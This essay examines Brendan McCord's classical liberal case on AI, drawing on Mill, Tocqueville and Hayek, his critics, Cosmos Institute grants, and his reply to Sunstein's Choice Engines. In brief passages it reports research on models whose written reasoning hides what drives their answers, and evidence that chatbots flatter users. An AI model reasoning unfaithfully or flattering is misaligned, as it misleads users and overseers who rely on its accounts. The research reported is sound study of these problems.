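# Brendan McCord's classical liberal case on AI: Mill, Tocqueville and free inquiry

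## What is McCord's "third way" on AI, and what makes it liberal?

Brendan McCord is a technology entrepreneur who founded and chairs the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, that funds and teaches people who build artificial intelligence. He argues that the gravest danger of AI is that people will lose the capacity to think and choose for themselves. His reasons come from classical liberalism, the political tradition that puts individual liberty, limited government, free exchange and open discussion first. Its early writers included John Locke, who based government on natural rights, and Montesquieu, who wanted to divide power so that nobody could abuse it. McCord relies most on John Stuart Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville, who in the nineteenth century added a fear of majorities and of well-meaning administrators.

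McCord came to philosophy late. After studying at MIT, he became a submarine officer and spent 610 days underwater, mostly beneath ice, he recalls in the Oxford podcast *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025). According to Big Think's profile *Brendan McCord*, he was the principal founder of the US Defense Department's first applied AI organisation and wrote the department's first AI strategy. He also founded two AI companies, which sold for $400 million. Around the time of the sales and the birth of his second child, he found he could not set out his beliefs on a single sheet of paper, and he began reading philosophy for three or four hours a night.

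### The manifesto of 2024

McCord announced the institute in January 2024 with a manifesto on its blog, *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*. "Existential pessimism" is his name for the belief that superintelligent AI may kill everyone, and for the politics of risk avoidance that goes with it. He identifies three schools within it: rationalism, a movement that grew up around the blogs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander; longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and effective altruism, which judges good deeds by their measured results. He estimated their funding at $883 million over ten years, and later raised the figure to about $1.5 billion.

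McCord writes that rationalists reduce reason to updating probabilities and scoring outcomes, a notion that Plato, Aristotle and Kant would not have recognised. He says longtermists focus on the extreme case and miss ordinary harms such as isolation, propaganda and the end of office jobs. Effective altruists, in his view, measure family love, courage in war and religious devotion on a single scale, as if they could be traded against each other. He says they also multiply a tiny probability of doom by an infinite loss, and the infinite result gives everything they do cosmic importance. McCord also objects to the remedy of a worldwide authority over dangerous technology, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has written in favour of. He fears that even a benevolent authority would reduce life to an "effortless administration of our needs and wants".

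Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible, and McCord disagrees with them as a fellow liberal. He shares the investor Marc Andreessen's view, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that markets discover and use knowledge scattered among millions of people. But Locke and Montesquieu thought that rights and limited, constitutional government had to guide progress, whereas accelerationists treat technology and capital as a machine that can govern itself. McCord argues that if AI is a tool, people must decide what it is for, which requires the moral argument accelerationists want to skip. If AI is instead the next step in nature's own process of optimisation, he argues, people are only its passive instruments, and talk of liberating them makes no sense.

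McCord calls his third way "balanced, enterprising optimism". He holds that the future is open and people are responsible for it, that progress is good but not an end in itself, and that catastrophe deserves attention alongside the loss of freedom, excellence, meaning and dignity. He borrows two Greek words for order, *taxis* for order designed from above and *kosmos* for order that grows from below, and sides with the second. He favours decentralised, gradual reform over redesigning society, even when the redesign is meant to reduce risk. This preference is the most clearly liberal part of his position, and it also puts him closer to the accelerationists than to the other camp. He says he shares the accelerationists' optimism "in key respects", but he offers the other camp little beyond sympathy for its concern.

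### Three pillars

In a December 2024 interview for the podcast American Optimist, McCord gave the programme three principles and a thinker for each. The host's notes, Lonsdale's *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, pair reason with Mill, decentralization with Tocqueville and human autonomy with Aristotle. McCord's 2024 launch post for the Cosmos Institute explains the terms. Reason, which McCord now usually calls truth-seeking, means pursuing truth through wide access to differing opinions. Decentralization means spreading power and decisions among many people and institutions, as Tocqueville saw Americans do in their voluntary associations. Autonomy means self-rule, or using one's own judgment to set and evaluate one's ends. It combines outward freedom from other people's control with a developed inner ability to deliberate. McCord distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to get what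 one wants.

Aristotle fits McCord's pillar of autonomy badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that the Greeks applied the word to self-governing cities, and that people widely came to think of autonomy as a property of persons only in the Enlightenment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* likewise dates to modern times the view that a person's self-government has basic moral weight, whatever their place in the cosmos or in society. McCord gets self-mastery, rational deliberation and courage from Aristotle, but a person could have these qualities of character while living under laws that leave them few choices.

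The pairings of thinkers with principles have also changed. McCord later moderated a three-day seminar at the Aspen Institute, and Kim, in *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar*, lists its core readings: Kant and Tocqueville for autonomy, Mill for truth-seeking, and Hayek for decentralization. These pairings fit the history better than the earlier ones.

### Reason as umpire, and a library as model

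Kant's essay "What is Enlightenment?" supplied the seminar's theme. Kant defines enlightenment as leaving a self-imposed immaturity in which people let others think for them, largely because it is convenient. Kim adds algorithms to the priests and experts who do this thinking for them.

McCord's ideal, as his manifesto puts it, is reason as "an umpire among the various competing views". The umpire must first set out each party's position as that party understands it, and can then try to see further than any of them. McCord does not expect final answers. He thinks the only genuine knowledge available may be a clear grasp of the permanent questions and why they are permanent. He pairs reason with hope, of the kind that led Bacon and Descartes to think science could relieve the human condition, and he credits the combination of classical liberalism and science with longer lives and less poverty.

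His favourite example of the Enlightenment in practice is Benjamin Franklin's subscription library, whose members pooled their money to buy books. According to the Cosmos Institute's *The Philosopher-Builder*, this broke the clergy and aristocrats' monopoly on learning. In a 2026 Q&A for Cosmos Institute readers, McCord says the library "made a philosophy of freedom socially real". He wants technologists to work the same way, and uses the term "philosopher-builder" for someone who decides what a tool is for before building it.

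McCord argues that people turned philosophy into law in the eighteenth century, when they wrote liberty and consent into constitutions, and must turn it into code in the twenty-first. The Human-Centered AI Lab at Oxford, which he helped found, is meant to do that. Its director, the philosopher Philipp Koralus, is working on what he calls an inquiry complex, software that raises counterarguments and the further questions behind a user's question, where an ordinary assistant would simply answer.

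The comparison with law is incomplete because Americans debated their constitution in public and ratified it, while a few engineers can choose a model's training objective without public debate or a vote. McCord sees the problem, since he complains in the same post of civic life shaped by systems "you never consented to and cannot inspect". Even code with good philosophy in it would be chosen by someone else. Franklin's library is the safer example of the two because joining was voluntary.

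### What liberalism takes from Aristotle

McCord thinks the Enlightenment inheritance falls short because liberal freedom on its own can slide into passivity, with people living under a state that manages them or satisfying preferences that an algorithm planted. He made this argument at the Lyceum Project, a Stanford and Oxford gathering on the site of Aristotle's school in Athens, and published his remarks as *Tool or Tyrant*. In his view, soft despotism, the usual name for the mild and protective power that Tocqueville feared, may be the defining threat of this century, as hard despotism was of the last.

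McCord borrows Aristotle's distinction between goods that people pursue for their own sake and goods that serve as means. Friendship, thought, making things and using the body are goods of the first kind. AI is a means, however well it talks, and it cannot give anyone the first kind of good, because those goods consist in doing something oneself. Tools are still not neutral, since they create dependence. McCord cites Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory, and adds that even the automatic toilet flusher removes a tiny act of virtue.

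McCord also corrects Aristotle, who thought that a virtuous order needed a ranking of purposes backed by law. McCord answers that markets produced modern medicine, cheap access to books and music, and the leisure that Aristotle prized, all without such a ranking. He thinks his hosts, the classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas, had undervalued this too. So he keeps Aristotle's account of a good life but rejects the legislator's role in enforcing it. Parents, teachers and builders may encourage people to live well, but the position remains liberal because the state may not force anyone to.

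### Two kinds of critic

People in AI safety did not recognise themselves in the manifesto. RobertM, a software engineer at Lightcone Infrastructure and an administrator of the forum LessWrong, replied there that McCord had treated each camp as an emotional stance and had not engaged with the reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. In RobertM's view, the calculation involving infinity was a straw man, because people working on the problem thought extinction likely enough that their case didn't depend on it. RobertM had met none who put the risk below 1%, and most put it between 5% and about 99.5% because of the capabilities and goals they expected future systems to have. An unnamed reader wrote that McCord had failed an ideological Turing test, which asks whether someone can state an opposing view well enough to pass as one of its holders.

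The complaint is fair by McCord's own standard, since his umpire has to begin with each party's position as that party understands it. It also matters to the argument, because gradual reform by trial and error works only if a society survives its errors. The case for it therefore depends on how likely fatal errors are, and the manifesto contains no estimate. The Aspen seminar did better, taking Bostrom's paper on dangerous inventions as a core reading. Kim reports a real objection to the paper, that Bostrom needs the future to be uncertain to justify alarm but predictable to justify his cure. This weakens the case for global surveillance but doesn't answer RobertM's question about the odds.

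R. J. Snell criticizes McCord from the opposite direction in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). Snell likes the search for a third way but thinks McCord's conception of reason is too thin to find one. An umpire who knows only the physics of a moving ball can't umpire without knowing what the game is for. Similarly, reason that only sorts arguments can help people pursue a goal but not judge which goals are worth having. Snell thinks liberalism can't help with that judgment because it leaves God, human nature and the human good to private life. This follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that ethics used to guide people from what they are to what they could become, and that the Enlightenment kept the moral rules but dropped that goal. Snell doesn't think reading the great books is enough either, because they contradict one another and a reader without a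 tradition in which to weigh them may become a relativist. Snell recommends the Aristotelian tradition, while admitting that it is one of several.

Snell's argument is strong against the umpire passage, but it is incomplete as an account of McCord. Snell discusses only the manifesto, and in the Lyceum remarks McCord takes up the tradition that Snell recommends. Even the manifesto is hardly neutral, given its commitments to dignity, excellence and individual judgment. Snell would probably still object that McCord wants Aristotle's goods without the account of human nature that supports them, since McCord says these goods can rest on ordinary experience and need not depend on natural purposes.

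*Choice and Excellence*, a defence of Mill's individualism, offers a liberal answer to Snell's point about tradition. It argues that people can start with ends and standards they never chose, revise them against one another, and arrive at a set that is both freely chosen and rationally justified. A follower of Mill can therefore accept that everybody begins inside some tradition. This does not answer the harder part of Snell's challenge, which is that an umpire needs a view of the good to rank ends and so cannot be neutral.

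### Are the pillars only conditions?

In the 2026 question-and-answer post, a reader named Turner Halle raised much the same problem. Halle wrote that the pillars are values not everyone shares and that China's AI strategy is also coherent and philosophical, and asked why anyone should prefer one set of defaults to the other. McCord replied that the pillars matter less as a moral doctrine than as conditions for holding any moral view. He argued that a moral framework has legitimate force over people only if they genuinely endorse it, which requires being able to reflect on it and make it their own. On this view, every moral commitment depends on autonomy, even one that ranks autonomy low.

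He tests this on two hard cases. The first is Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which subordinates individual judgment to total welfare. Yet Bentham needed bold, independent judgment to invent it, and anyone who adopts it must use that capacity too. The second is the Ash'ari school of Islamic theology, which holds that God's command makes something right and that reason does not discover what is right independently. McCord calls this a genuine challenge, but answers that a person who freely chooses to submit is doing something "categorically different" from a person who never had the choice.

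The argument shows that autonomy is necessary, at least for moral commitment as McCord understands it, but not that it is foundational, if that means valuable in itself or prior to other values. Being alive is also necessary for endorsing anything. McCord reports in the manifesto that rationalists treat the preservation of life as a precondition of every other good, yet he does not conclude that survival should override freedom. He cannot accept this inference for autonomy and reject it for survival. The argument also requires only a minimum of autonomy. Someone could judge carefully once, become a utilitarian, and from then on let a machine make every decision, and nothing in the Bentham example shows that this person has gone wrong.

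McCord anticipates part of this. He says the view that autonomy is merely a necessary instrument is unstable, because the goods autonomy serves become moral goods for a person only when that person can adopt them as their own. But that assumes the point in dispute. An Ash'ari theologian thinks God's command binds people who have not endorsed it, and a utilitarian thinks relief from pain is good for a baby who cannot endorse anything. A free convert may well differ from someone who never had a choice, but that would not show that the command gets its authority from being chosen.

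McCord gave a better argument in his conversation with Green. He argued that love, family, creative work and the pursuit of wisdom cannot come to anyone "on a platter", because striving for them is part of what they are. If so, self-direction is part of a good life and valuable in itself, and a bare minimum of it is not enough. This is also a view about how people should live, much closer to Aristotle than to neutrality between ways of life, and McCord has to defend it against people who hold a different one.

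## How does he use Mill to defend free inquiry?

McCord takes his idea of truth-seeking, one of his three pillars, from the second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues there that neither governments nor public opinion should silence anyone's views, because people lose by it whether the view is right or wrong. If the view is right, they lose the truth, and whoever silenced it assumed they could not be mistaken. Often the view is partly right. The prevailing opinion is rarely the whole truth, and people find the missing part only when opposing opinions collide. If the view is wrong, people who hold the true opinion still need someone to dispute theirs. Otherwise they forget the reasons for their belief and then what it means, and it becomes a "dead dogma" that they recite without acting on it.

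This rests on Mill's view that human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes. Experience alone doesn't correct them, since people have to discuss what an experience means. But Mill doesn't give everything people say the same absolute protection. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but society may stop a speaker from saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The legal scholar Vincent Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, explains that the cases differ because the newspaper contributes to people's opinions, while the speaker is inciting the mob to act.

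McCord and his colleagues condense the chapter into Mill's Trident: people make mistakes, opposing views improve ideas, and even true beliefs need regular questioning. This keeps Mill's main points but turns his reasons not to silence others into a set of habits. A company could follow Mill's arguments by leaving opinions alone, but one that builds an assistant around the Trident has to present opposing views to its users. Mill would probably have approved, since he wanted people to contest received opinions "vigorously and earnestly". But his arguments against silencing don't show that anyone has a duty to supply opposing views.

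### From a ministry of truth to a search result

McCord applied Mill to AI in an early 2025 talk at ARC, the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship (*Transcript of A $1 Trillion AI revolution Is Coming*). Elon Musk had spoken of raising AI to be truth-seeking, and McCord asked what kind of truth he meant. Under what McCord calls an "AI ministry of truth", a few people would decide what is true and machines would hand out the approved answers. He prefers a "marketplace of ideas", where truth comes out of a clash of perspectives. He fears that centralised systems, built in the name of safety, would suppress certain views and gradually narrow what people are able to think.

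McCord told the audience that Mill wanted every opinion to compete in the marketplace of ideas. The phrase came after Mill and grew out of twentieth-century American court opinions, especially a 1919 dissent in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of truth and the competition of the market. The difference matters because sellers in a market supply what buyers want, while Mill expected people to follow a "morality of public discussion" by condemning bigotry and lack of candour on every side and honouring anyone who states an opponent's case fairly.

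In May 2025 McCord wrote a fuller version for the magazine Reason, *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?*, with Philipp Koralus and Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation. They argue that companies can make ideas disappear without banning them. Engineers write ranking rules that users can't see, lawyers worry about liability, and developers train filters to remove anything that looks risky. Users then accept the default recommendation and stop asking questions.

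Their example is a child with asthma who might do better on an off-label treatment, a medicine that doctors prescribe for a use the regulator has not approved. Thousands of people have used it successfully, but an AI search may show only approved protocols. Nobody has banned the medicine or lied about it, but the parents never learn of it, so they don't ask their doctor. Once most people rely on a few such systems, they may believe that no alternative is worth investigating. In Mill's terms, the family has lost a true opinion because it was hidden from them.

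The example is hypothetical, and McCord and his co-authors assume the answer by calling the hidden medicine "lifesaving", which the company running the search cannot know. Thousands of people will vouch for remedies that do nothing, so a count of successes doesn't show that a medicine works without a count of failures. Mill also supports their case less than he seems to. He rejects interference with people for their own good, but he accepts it to prevent harm to others, and these parents are choosing for a child. He would, however, give absolute protection to the debate over whether the medicine works. An assistant could respect that debate by describing the approved treatment first and then the alternatives doctors use, with the evidence for each.

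### Is a low ranking a kind of silencing?

Mill wrote about people who punish or shun a speaker, and a company that ranks an idea low does neither. Blasi nevertheless thinks Mill's concern with private power has held up well. Mill considered social pressure worse than many kinds of political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape", and the owners of a dominant platform can now influence public opinion as much as legislators can. But Mill was thinking mainly of majorities enforcing their customs, and he approved of private pressure that keeps discussion honest, as long as it doesn't depend on which side a speaker takes. Blasi concludes that a platform's efforts against disinformation can be consistent with *On Liberty*.

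Every answer leaves something out, so omission alone can't count as suppression. A filter resembles the suppression Mill feared if its designers exclude ideas because of the side those ideas take, and users have nowhere else to look. Ranking treatments by the strength of the evidence isn't taking sides in this sense. Hiding every unapproved treatment comes closer, because it treats those a regulator hasn't ruled on as if they had been rejected. McCord's comparison with censorship is therefore strong only where one model dominates, since users could otherwise put the same question to another.

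Blasi also asks whether digital media have destroyed the benefits that Mill expected from discussion. Speakers exaggerate to win attention, audiences shut out opinions they dislike, and organised groups can drown out an opponent. He thinks Mill could deny protection to disinformation and harassment but not to sheer volume, so the only defence against volume is an audience that refuses to be swayed by it. He weighs these losses against new voices and easier access to knowledge, and concludes that an open mind matters most when it is hardest to achieve. That may be true, but it sets a goal and doesn't show that discussion still corrects people's errors.

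The Cosmos Institute addresses the same problem in an unsigned essay, *AI doesn't seek truth, people do*. It grants that algorithms built to hold attention can spread a falsehood while protecting it from rebuttal, but argues that the same technology can carry corrections further. Its model is Community Notes on X, where users write corrections that become visible when people with different viewpoints rate them helpful. The institute admits that notes can arrive late, miss many posts, and never appear if raters don't agree. These limits are serious when the falsehood is about medicine or an election next week.

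Blasi points out that Mill never uses the word "autonomy" in *On Liberty*, and he reads the chapter as an argument from good consequences, though he notes that other Mill scholars disagree. This is awkward for McCord in particular, because he puts autonomy first and also warns that AI is shaping thought. If free discussion deserved protection because people's opinions are their own, evidence that machines shape those opinions would weaken the case for it. Someone who argues from consequences can count the loss of independence as a harm and still find discussion worth protecting. McCord can answer that people should then recover their independence, but until they do, he needs Mill's argument from consequences.

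### Does AI guide a fifth of waking life?

McCord's sense of urgency rests partly on the claim that AI guides about one-fifth of people's waking hours, which he and his co-authors attribute in the Reason essay to "our 2024 time-use analysis". They don't say whom they studied, which activities they counted or how they separated AI's influence from ordinary use of a device, and McCord gives no method when he repeats the figure elsewhere. He comes closest to a definition in a February 2025 Spectator Australia article, *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?*, where he writes that AI mediates this time "through smartphones, automated systems, and digital interfaces".

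A fifth of a sixteen-hour waking day is more than three hours. *The Attention Wars*, from the research firm EMARKETER, estimates that the average American adult spends about 16 minutes a day with generative AI, and that people who use it spend just over half an hour. McCord's figure must consist mostly of other things, presumably social media feeds, recommendations and searches. Using a different measure, Google reports that people's conversations with AI span activities that fill 98% of Americans' waking hours, but also that in the median occupation with any AI use, workers use it for only 21% of tasks.

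A fifth may be a fair estimate of the time people spend on screens where an algorithm has chosen what they see, but it isn't evidence that AI guides their thinking for three hours a day. McCord uses "mediates", "shapes" and "guides" as if they meant the same thing. How people spend that time also affects his remedies. If most of it goes to feeds, comparing two chatbots' answers will do little to help.

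### Open weights and the freedom to leave

McCord and his co-authors want courts to keep restraining government censorship, but constitutional protections don't apply to private AI systems. They begin with transparency. They welcome Meta's release of the weights of its model Llama 3 (the numbers that make up the model), but don't think it is enough, because Meta still kept much out of view, almost nobody can afford the computing needed to reproduce such a model, and many other leading systems remain entirely closed.

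A project the institute later funded illustrates what outsiders can do with access to a model's internals. Giovanni Occhipinti, a visiting researcher at Oxford, worked on models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect what drives their answers. The institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* reports that his classifiers, which read a model's internal states, identified such reasoning with over 90% accuracy. By adjusting the internal activity, he restored readable reasoning in up to 46% of cases. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, which is a better argument for open weights than the one in the Reason essay.

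Competition is a further remedy. Developers choose which data matter and what goals a model should pursue, so if one model dominates, its developers' choices set the limits of debate for everybody. McCord and his co-authors want people to compare models side by side to spot mistakes, and to move their attention and data freely between systems. The right to take data along matters because an assistant that has learned a user's habits is hard to give up. In principle, this is a good answer to Mill's worry about means of escape.

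### A million dollars for prototypes

The authors also want companies and independent programmers to build free inquiry into their products. They suggest an AI challenger that attacks a user's assumptions, an arena where people watch models debate, and a tamper-proof public log of every answer a model gives. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) makes the scholarly case for the challenger, which resembles Koralus's inquiry complex. Koralus thinks people who refuse AI's help may become ineffective in a complicated world, so he wants AI to help people while leaving the judgment to them.

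FIRE (2025) and the Cosmos Institute launched a $1 million grant programme for such projects on 16 May 2025. The sum includes computing credits. Most awards are between $1,000 and $10,000, and recipients have 90 days to produce a working prototype. *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 projects, including BotBicker, a tournament in which people judge debating models, and TruthLens, which compares the outputs of different models to detect censorship. *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees*, from 2026, lists two later projects that keep logs. The Anti Lethe Machine is a verifiable record of how AI answers change, and the Free Speech Ledger tracks how models treat lawful but contested speech.

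Many of these are still prototypes, and a log of answers records changes but doesn't show whether the new answers are better. Researchers at Oxford gave the challenger an early trial by building Consider, on which a user states an opinion on a painful moral topic, chooses how disagreeable the AI should be and argues with it for ten minutes. They then held a seminar with 16 experts from philosophy, psychology and other fields. The institute reports that even the experts instinctively tried to win the argument when they were supposed to be reflecting on their views.

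Mill would also have doubted artificial challengers because he wanted people to hear objections from critics who believe them, and a model set to a chosen level of disagreeableness doesn't believe its objections. Yet he thought that people without such a critic should do the critic's work themselves, "with much greater labor". A machine that does some of that work seems a reasonable second best, provided that people don't come to prefer it to other people.

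Priori, by the grantee Steven Molotnikov, identifies the unstated choices in an AI answer, such as its tone, emphasis and assumed values, and places them beside the text as controls the user can change, according to the institute's *Cosmos Grants* page. This is the most direct response to McCord's complaint about invisible ranking and defaults. Molotnikov and another grantee, Cathy Fang, are studying how Priori affects users' autonomy, but they have not reported results. McCord himself is cautious about the whole effort, writing in *A Letter, Year End 2025* that principles like truth-seeking "don't map easily onto architecture choices".

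### Does competition reward truth or flattery?

The programme's most informative result so far comes from an experiment it partly funded. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for good influence that doesn't require anyone to decide which political opinions are correct. It uses deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its opinions again. The paper argues that if a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as this process, that is some reason to think its influence is benign.

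In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, 65 in all, from earlier deliberative polls, and a control group chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views. Across the proposals, opinion tended to shift as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so the policy discussions caused it.

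This is encouraging for McCord's hope that AI can be a partner in inquiry, though similar shifts could have different causes, and the experiment didn't test whether people understood their own opinions any better. One exception was the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which narrowed by 0.31 points on an eleven-point scale in the original polls but hardly moved after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models tell users what they want to hear more than a fellow citizen of the other party would, but they did not confirm this. Mill might not have minded the lack of convergence, since he wanted people to face opposition and didn't need them to end up agreeing.

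The comparison between models is a bigger problem for McCord's main remedy. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models affected people's views, and cite earlier work showing that political biases are highly correlated across models. Comparing two models exposes a mistake only if they don't both make it. Six companies can compete hard for customers and still give them much the same view of the world, without creating the contest of opinions Mill had in mind.

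Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities, although the two had similar effects on opinion. Customers who choose by such impressions are therefore not choosing the model with the better influence. MIT researchers say in *3 Questions* that people naturally like affirmation, and that a chatbot that constantly validates them can reinforce unhealthy beliefs and harmful decisions.

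McCord and his co-authors list flattery among the dangers of AI. Users' freedom to switch does not remove this danger and may make it worse, because a company that challenges its users risks losing them to one that doesn't. *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes a project funded by the institute in which the psychologist Steve Rathje is trying to build an AI that doesn't flatter people but that they still enjoy using. McCord's case for competition depends a good deal on whether anyone can build such an AI.

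## Why does he say that good AI advice can make people less free?

McCord worries more about AI advice so good that people stop deciding for themselves than about bad advice from chatbots that flatter them. He made this argument most fully in 2026, in reply to Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Sunstein wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler. A nudge makes people more likely to choose one option without removing the others. For example, an employer might enroll its staff in a pension plan but let them opt out.

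### Sunstein's case for Choice Engines

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that AI can serve liberal goals, and he starts from the reasons Mill and Hayek gave for letting people choose. He had explained his reading of them in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020). Mill thought ordinary people know far more about their own lives than any outsider can, while officials rely on general presumptions that may be wrong or not fit the case. Hayek likewise argued for liberty mainly on the ground that everyone knows very little of what other people know. Sunstein finds this plausible as a general rule but says it has taken "a real battering" from research on human error. People often lack information, and many have a present bias, which means they give too much weight to a choice's immediate drawbacks and too little to its later ones.

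Sunstein thinks Choice Engines can correct such mistakes. In *Brave New World?* (2024) he defines them as tools, usually online, that use information about a person's situation and preferences to make recommendations. One of his examples is a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer with present bias might turn it down. A Choice Engine could ask what she values in a car and rank the options as Good, Better and Best, or show a single car marked "Best For You" and reveal the others on request. Sunstein has in mind systems that the law authorises or even requires.

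Sunstein wants to use AI for this because mass nudges often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same defect, and the average person in a large sample would pay about a dollar to avoid seeing them. A personalised system could warn only the people who would benefit. Sunstein recognises that a Choice Engine may be biased or serve its owner, and he asks for legal safeguards against manipulation. He also distinguishes degrees of paternalism, and his liberal version leaves people free to refuse. A plain menu of options need not be paternalistic at all, "are you sure?" questions and extra clicks are moderately paternalistic, and a ban on the other options is highly paternalistic.

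### The reason that better information can't answer

In *Brave New Nudge*, his reply on the Cosmos Institute's blog, McCord writes that the Choice Engine's greatest danger "is that it works". He grants that it could improve people's decisions and keep every option open, but he objects that Sunstein noticed something in Mill and then ignored it. Sunstein remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge "but the music is romantic", and McCord thinks the music matters more. In the third chapter, Mill writes that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only in making a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. On this view, choosing is valuable mainly because it develops these powers in the person who chooses.

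The chapter supports McCord well. In *On Liberty* Mill gives three reasons why a person shouldn't simply follow custom. First, other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, they may have read it correctly, but it may not suit this person. Third, even a good custom that suits him develops nothing in him if he follows it merely because it is the custom. A well-informed, personalised machine could largely remove the first two reasons, but not the third. Mill imagines a man "guided in some good path" without using his own judgment, and asks what he would be worth as a human being.

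Mill objects to thoughtless conformity, though. He says that other people's experience is evidence with "a claim to his deference", and that an adult's task is to interpret it and decide how far it applies. A buyer who reads the reasons behind a recommendation, compares them with her own needs and then accepts it has done what Mill asks. Mill's rule against coercion also permits good advice, since he names reasoning, persuading and entreating as proper ways to influence someone for their own good. McCord's argument applies to people who accept recommendations without thinking about them, so he has to show that Choice Engines will produce many such people.

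### Hayek on both sides

McCord makes a similar complaint about Sunstein's use of Hayek. Sunstein presents dispersed knowledge as something that markets gather and that AI might gather better. McCord answers that much of this knowledge doesn't exist until people act under uncertainty, bear the consequences and adjust. A buyer who has never had to choose between a bigger car and a holiday may have no preference between them for an AI to discover.

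Koralus shows what this could mean for pensions, a standard example of successful nudging. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension tied to their final salary, so it made sense to accept what the employer offered without further thought. After reforms, the same habit began to hurt them. Automatically enrolling people in an index fund helps them now, but it also keeps the habit going, and the economy may change again. Koralus would therefore judge a default partly by whether it leaves people able to adapt when it no longer serves them.

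McCord overreaches when he extends Hayek's objection from coercion to help. He quotes Hayek's line that coercion "eliminates an individual as a thinking and valuing person", and argues that a machine could do this without coercing anybody. But in the same sentence Hayek adds that coercion turns the person into a tool for someone else's ends, which a system serving its buyer's own ends does not do. Hayek also admired prices because they let people respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he approvingly quotes Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances as people become able to do a greater number of important things without thinking about them, which is close to a defence of Choice Engines.

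### One car, then ten years of choices

McCord describes a woman who asks a well-designed Choice Engine which car to buy and takes its advice. She may well get a better car than she would have found alone, and Sunstein counts that as a gain in welfare. But if the engine weighed the options for her, she didn't have to ask herself what she cares about or put up with being unsure. McCord says doing this once has a trivial effect.

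He then supposes that she does it for every significant choice over a decade. Each decision is excellent on its own, and she is free to refuse each recommendation. But by the end she is so out of practice that she can't tell when refusing would be wise. McCord describes this as a gain in agency and a loss of autonomy, since she gets more of what she wants but her own judgment no longer determines what she wants.

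In *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, Johnathan Bi (2025), who runs Cosmos with McCord, describes a friend who has gone some way in this direction. The friend asks ChatGPT where to eat, what to text women on dating apps and what to do each day. Bi calls him one of the smartest people he knows, and says ChatGPT already picks better restaurants than his friend does.

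McCord's second argument would hold even if the woman's judgment stayed sharp. Choice Engines are supposed to steer people towards what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases, but someone must decide what counts as a bias. A buyer who turns down the $8,000 saving may be short-sighted, or she may have a good use for $800 this month. McCord says the engine will decide, and he calls the gradual transfer of priorities from person to machine "constitutional drift". Her later preferences depend partly on earlier recommendations, so after enough rounds her preferences and the engine's recommendations match. Her satisfaction then can't show that the advice was good, because the advice helped to produce the standard she judges it by.

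Sunstein partly answers this in his earlier work, where he compares acceptable paternalism to a GPS device that helps drivers reach a destination they chose themselves. But he admits that regulators rarely deal with people's ultimate ends, and holds that even those ends don't always deserve respect, for example when they lead to an early death and bring too little benefit. If so, the Choice Engine may sometimes change people's goals as well as how they pursue them, which is what McCord fears.

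McCord's claim that reliance compounds is less well supported. He reasons that the more an engine outperforms someone, the more sensible it is for her to defer to it, and the more she defers, the further she falls behind. This assumes that judgment is a single general capacity, so that delegating car purchases weakens a person's judgment about work or friendship. Most people buy only a few cars in a lifetime and never live with the ones they rejected, so they get little practice at choosing cars even without AI. Mill himself says that a person uses qualities such as judgment "exactly in proportion" to how much of his conduct he decides for himself, so delegating a small part of life should weaken them only a little.

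He is more convincing about manipulation. Sunstein's safeguards are easier to enforce if users notice when a system starts to serve somebody else's interests, and people who have deferred to an honest adviser for years will find that hard to notice. Koralus points out that personalisation makes it even harder. Everyone sees the same warning on a bottle of soda and can argue about it in public, but if each person receives different nudges, nobody sees the whole policy.

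### "Autocomplete for life"

McCord calls the extreme case "autocomplete for life". Koralus credits the phrase to the December 2024 podcast in which McCord talked about Aristotle. McCord explains it in the video *Will AI erode human autonomy, or help us preserve it?*, which Big Think made with the institute. AI already finishes people's sentences, sorts their email and chooses the next song. Soon, he says, it could silently settle a person's next decision, job, relationship or purpose. He appeals to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the German philosopher who gave Mill the ideal of self-development that runs through Mill's third chapter.

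The comparison is apt because autocomplete doesn't force anyone to accept a suggestion, but makes accepting one easier than thinking of another word. It bases its suggestions on what people have written before. The phrase also lumps together choices of very different importance, but so does Sunstein, whose list of possible uses for Choice Engines includes shavers, ties and romantic partners.

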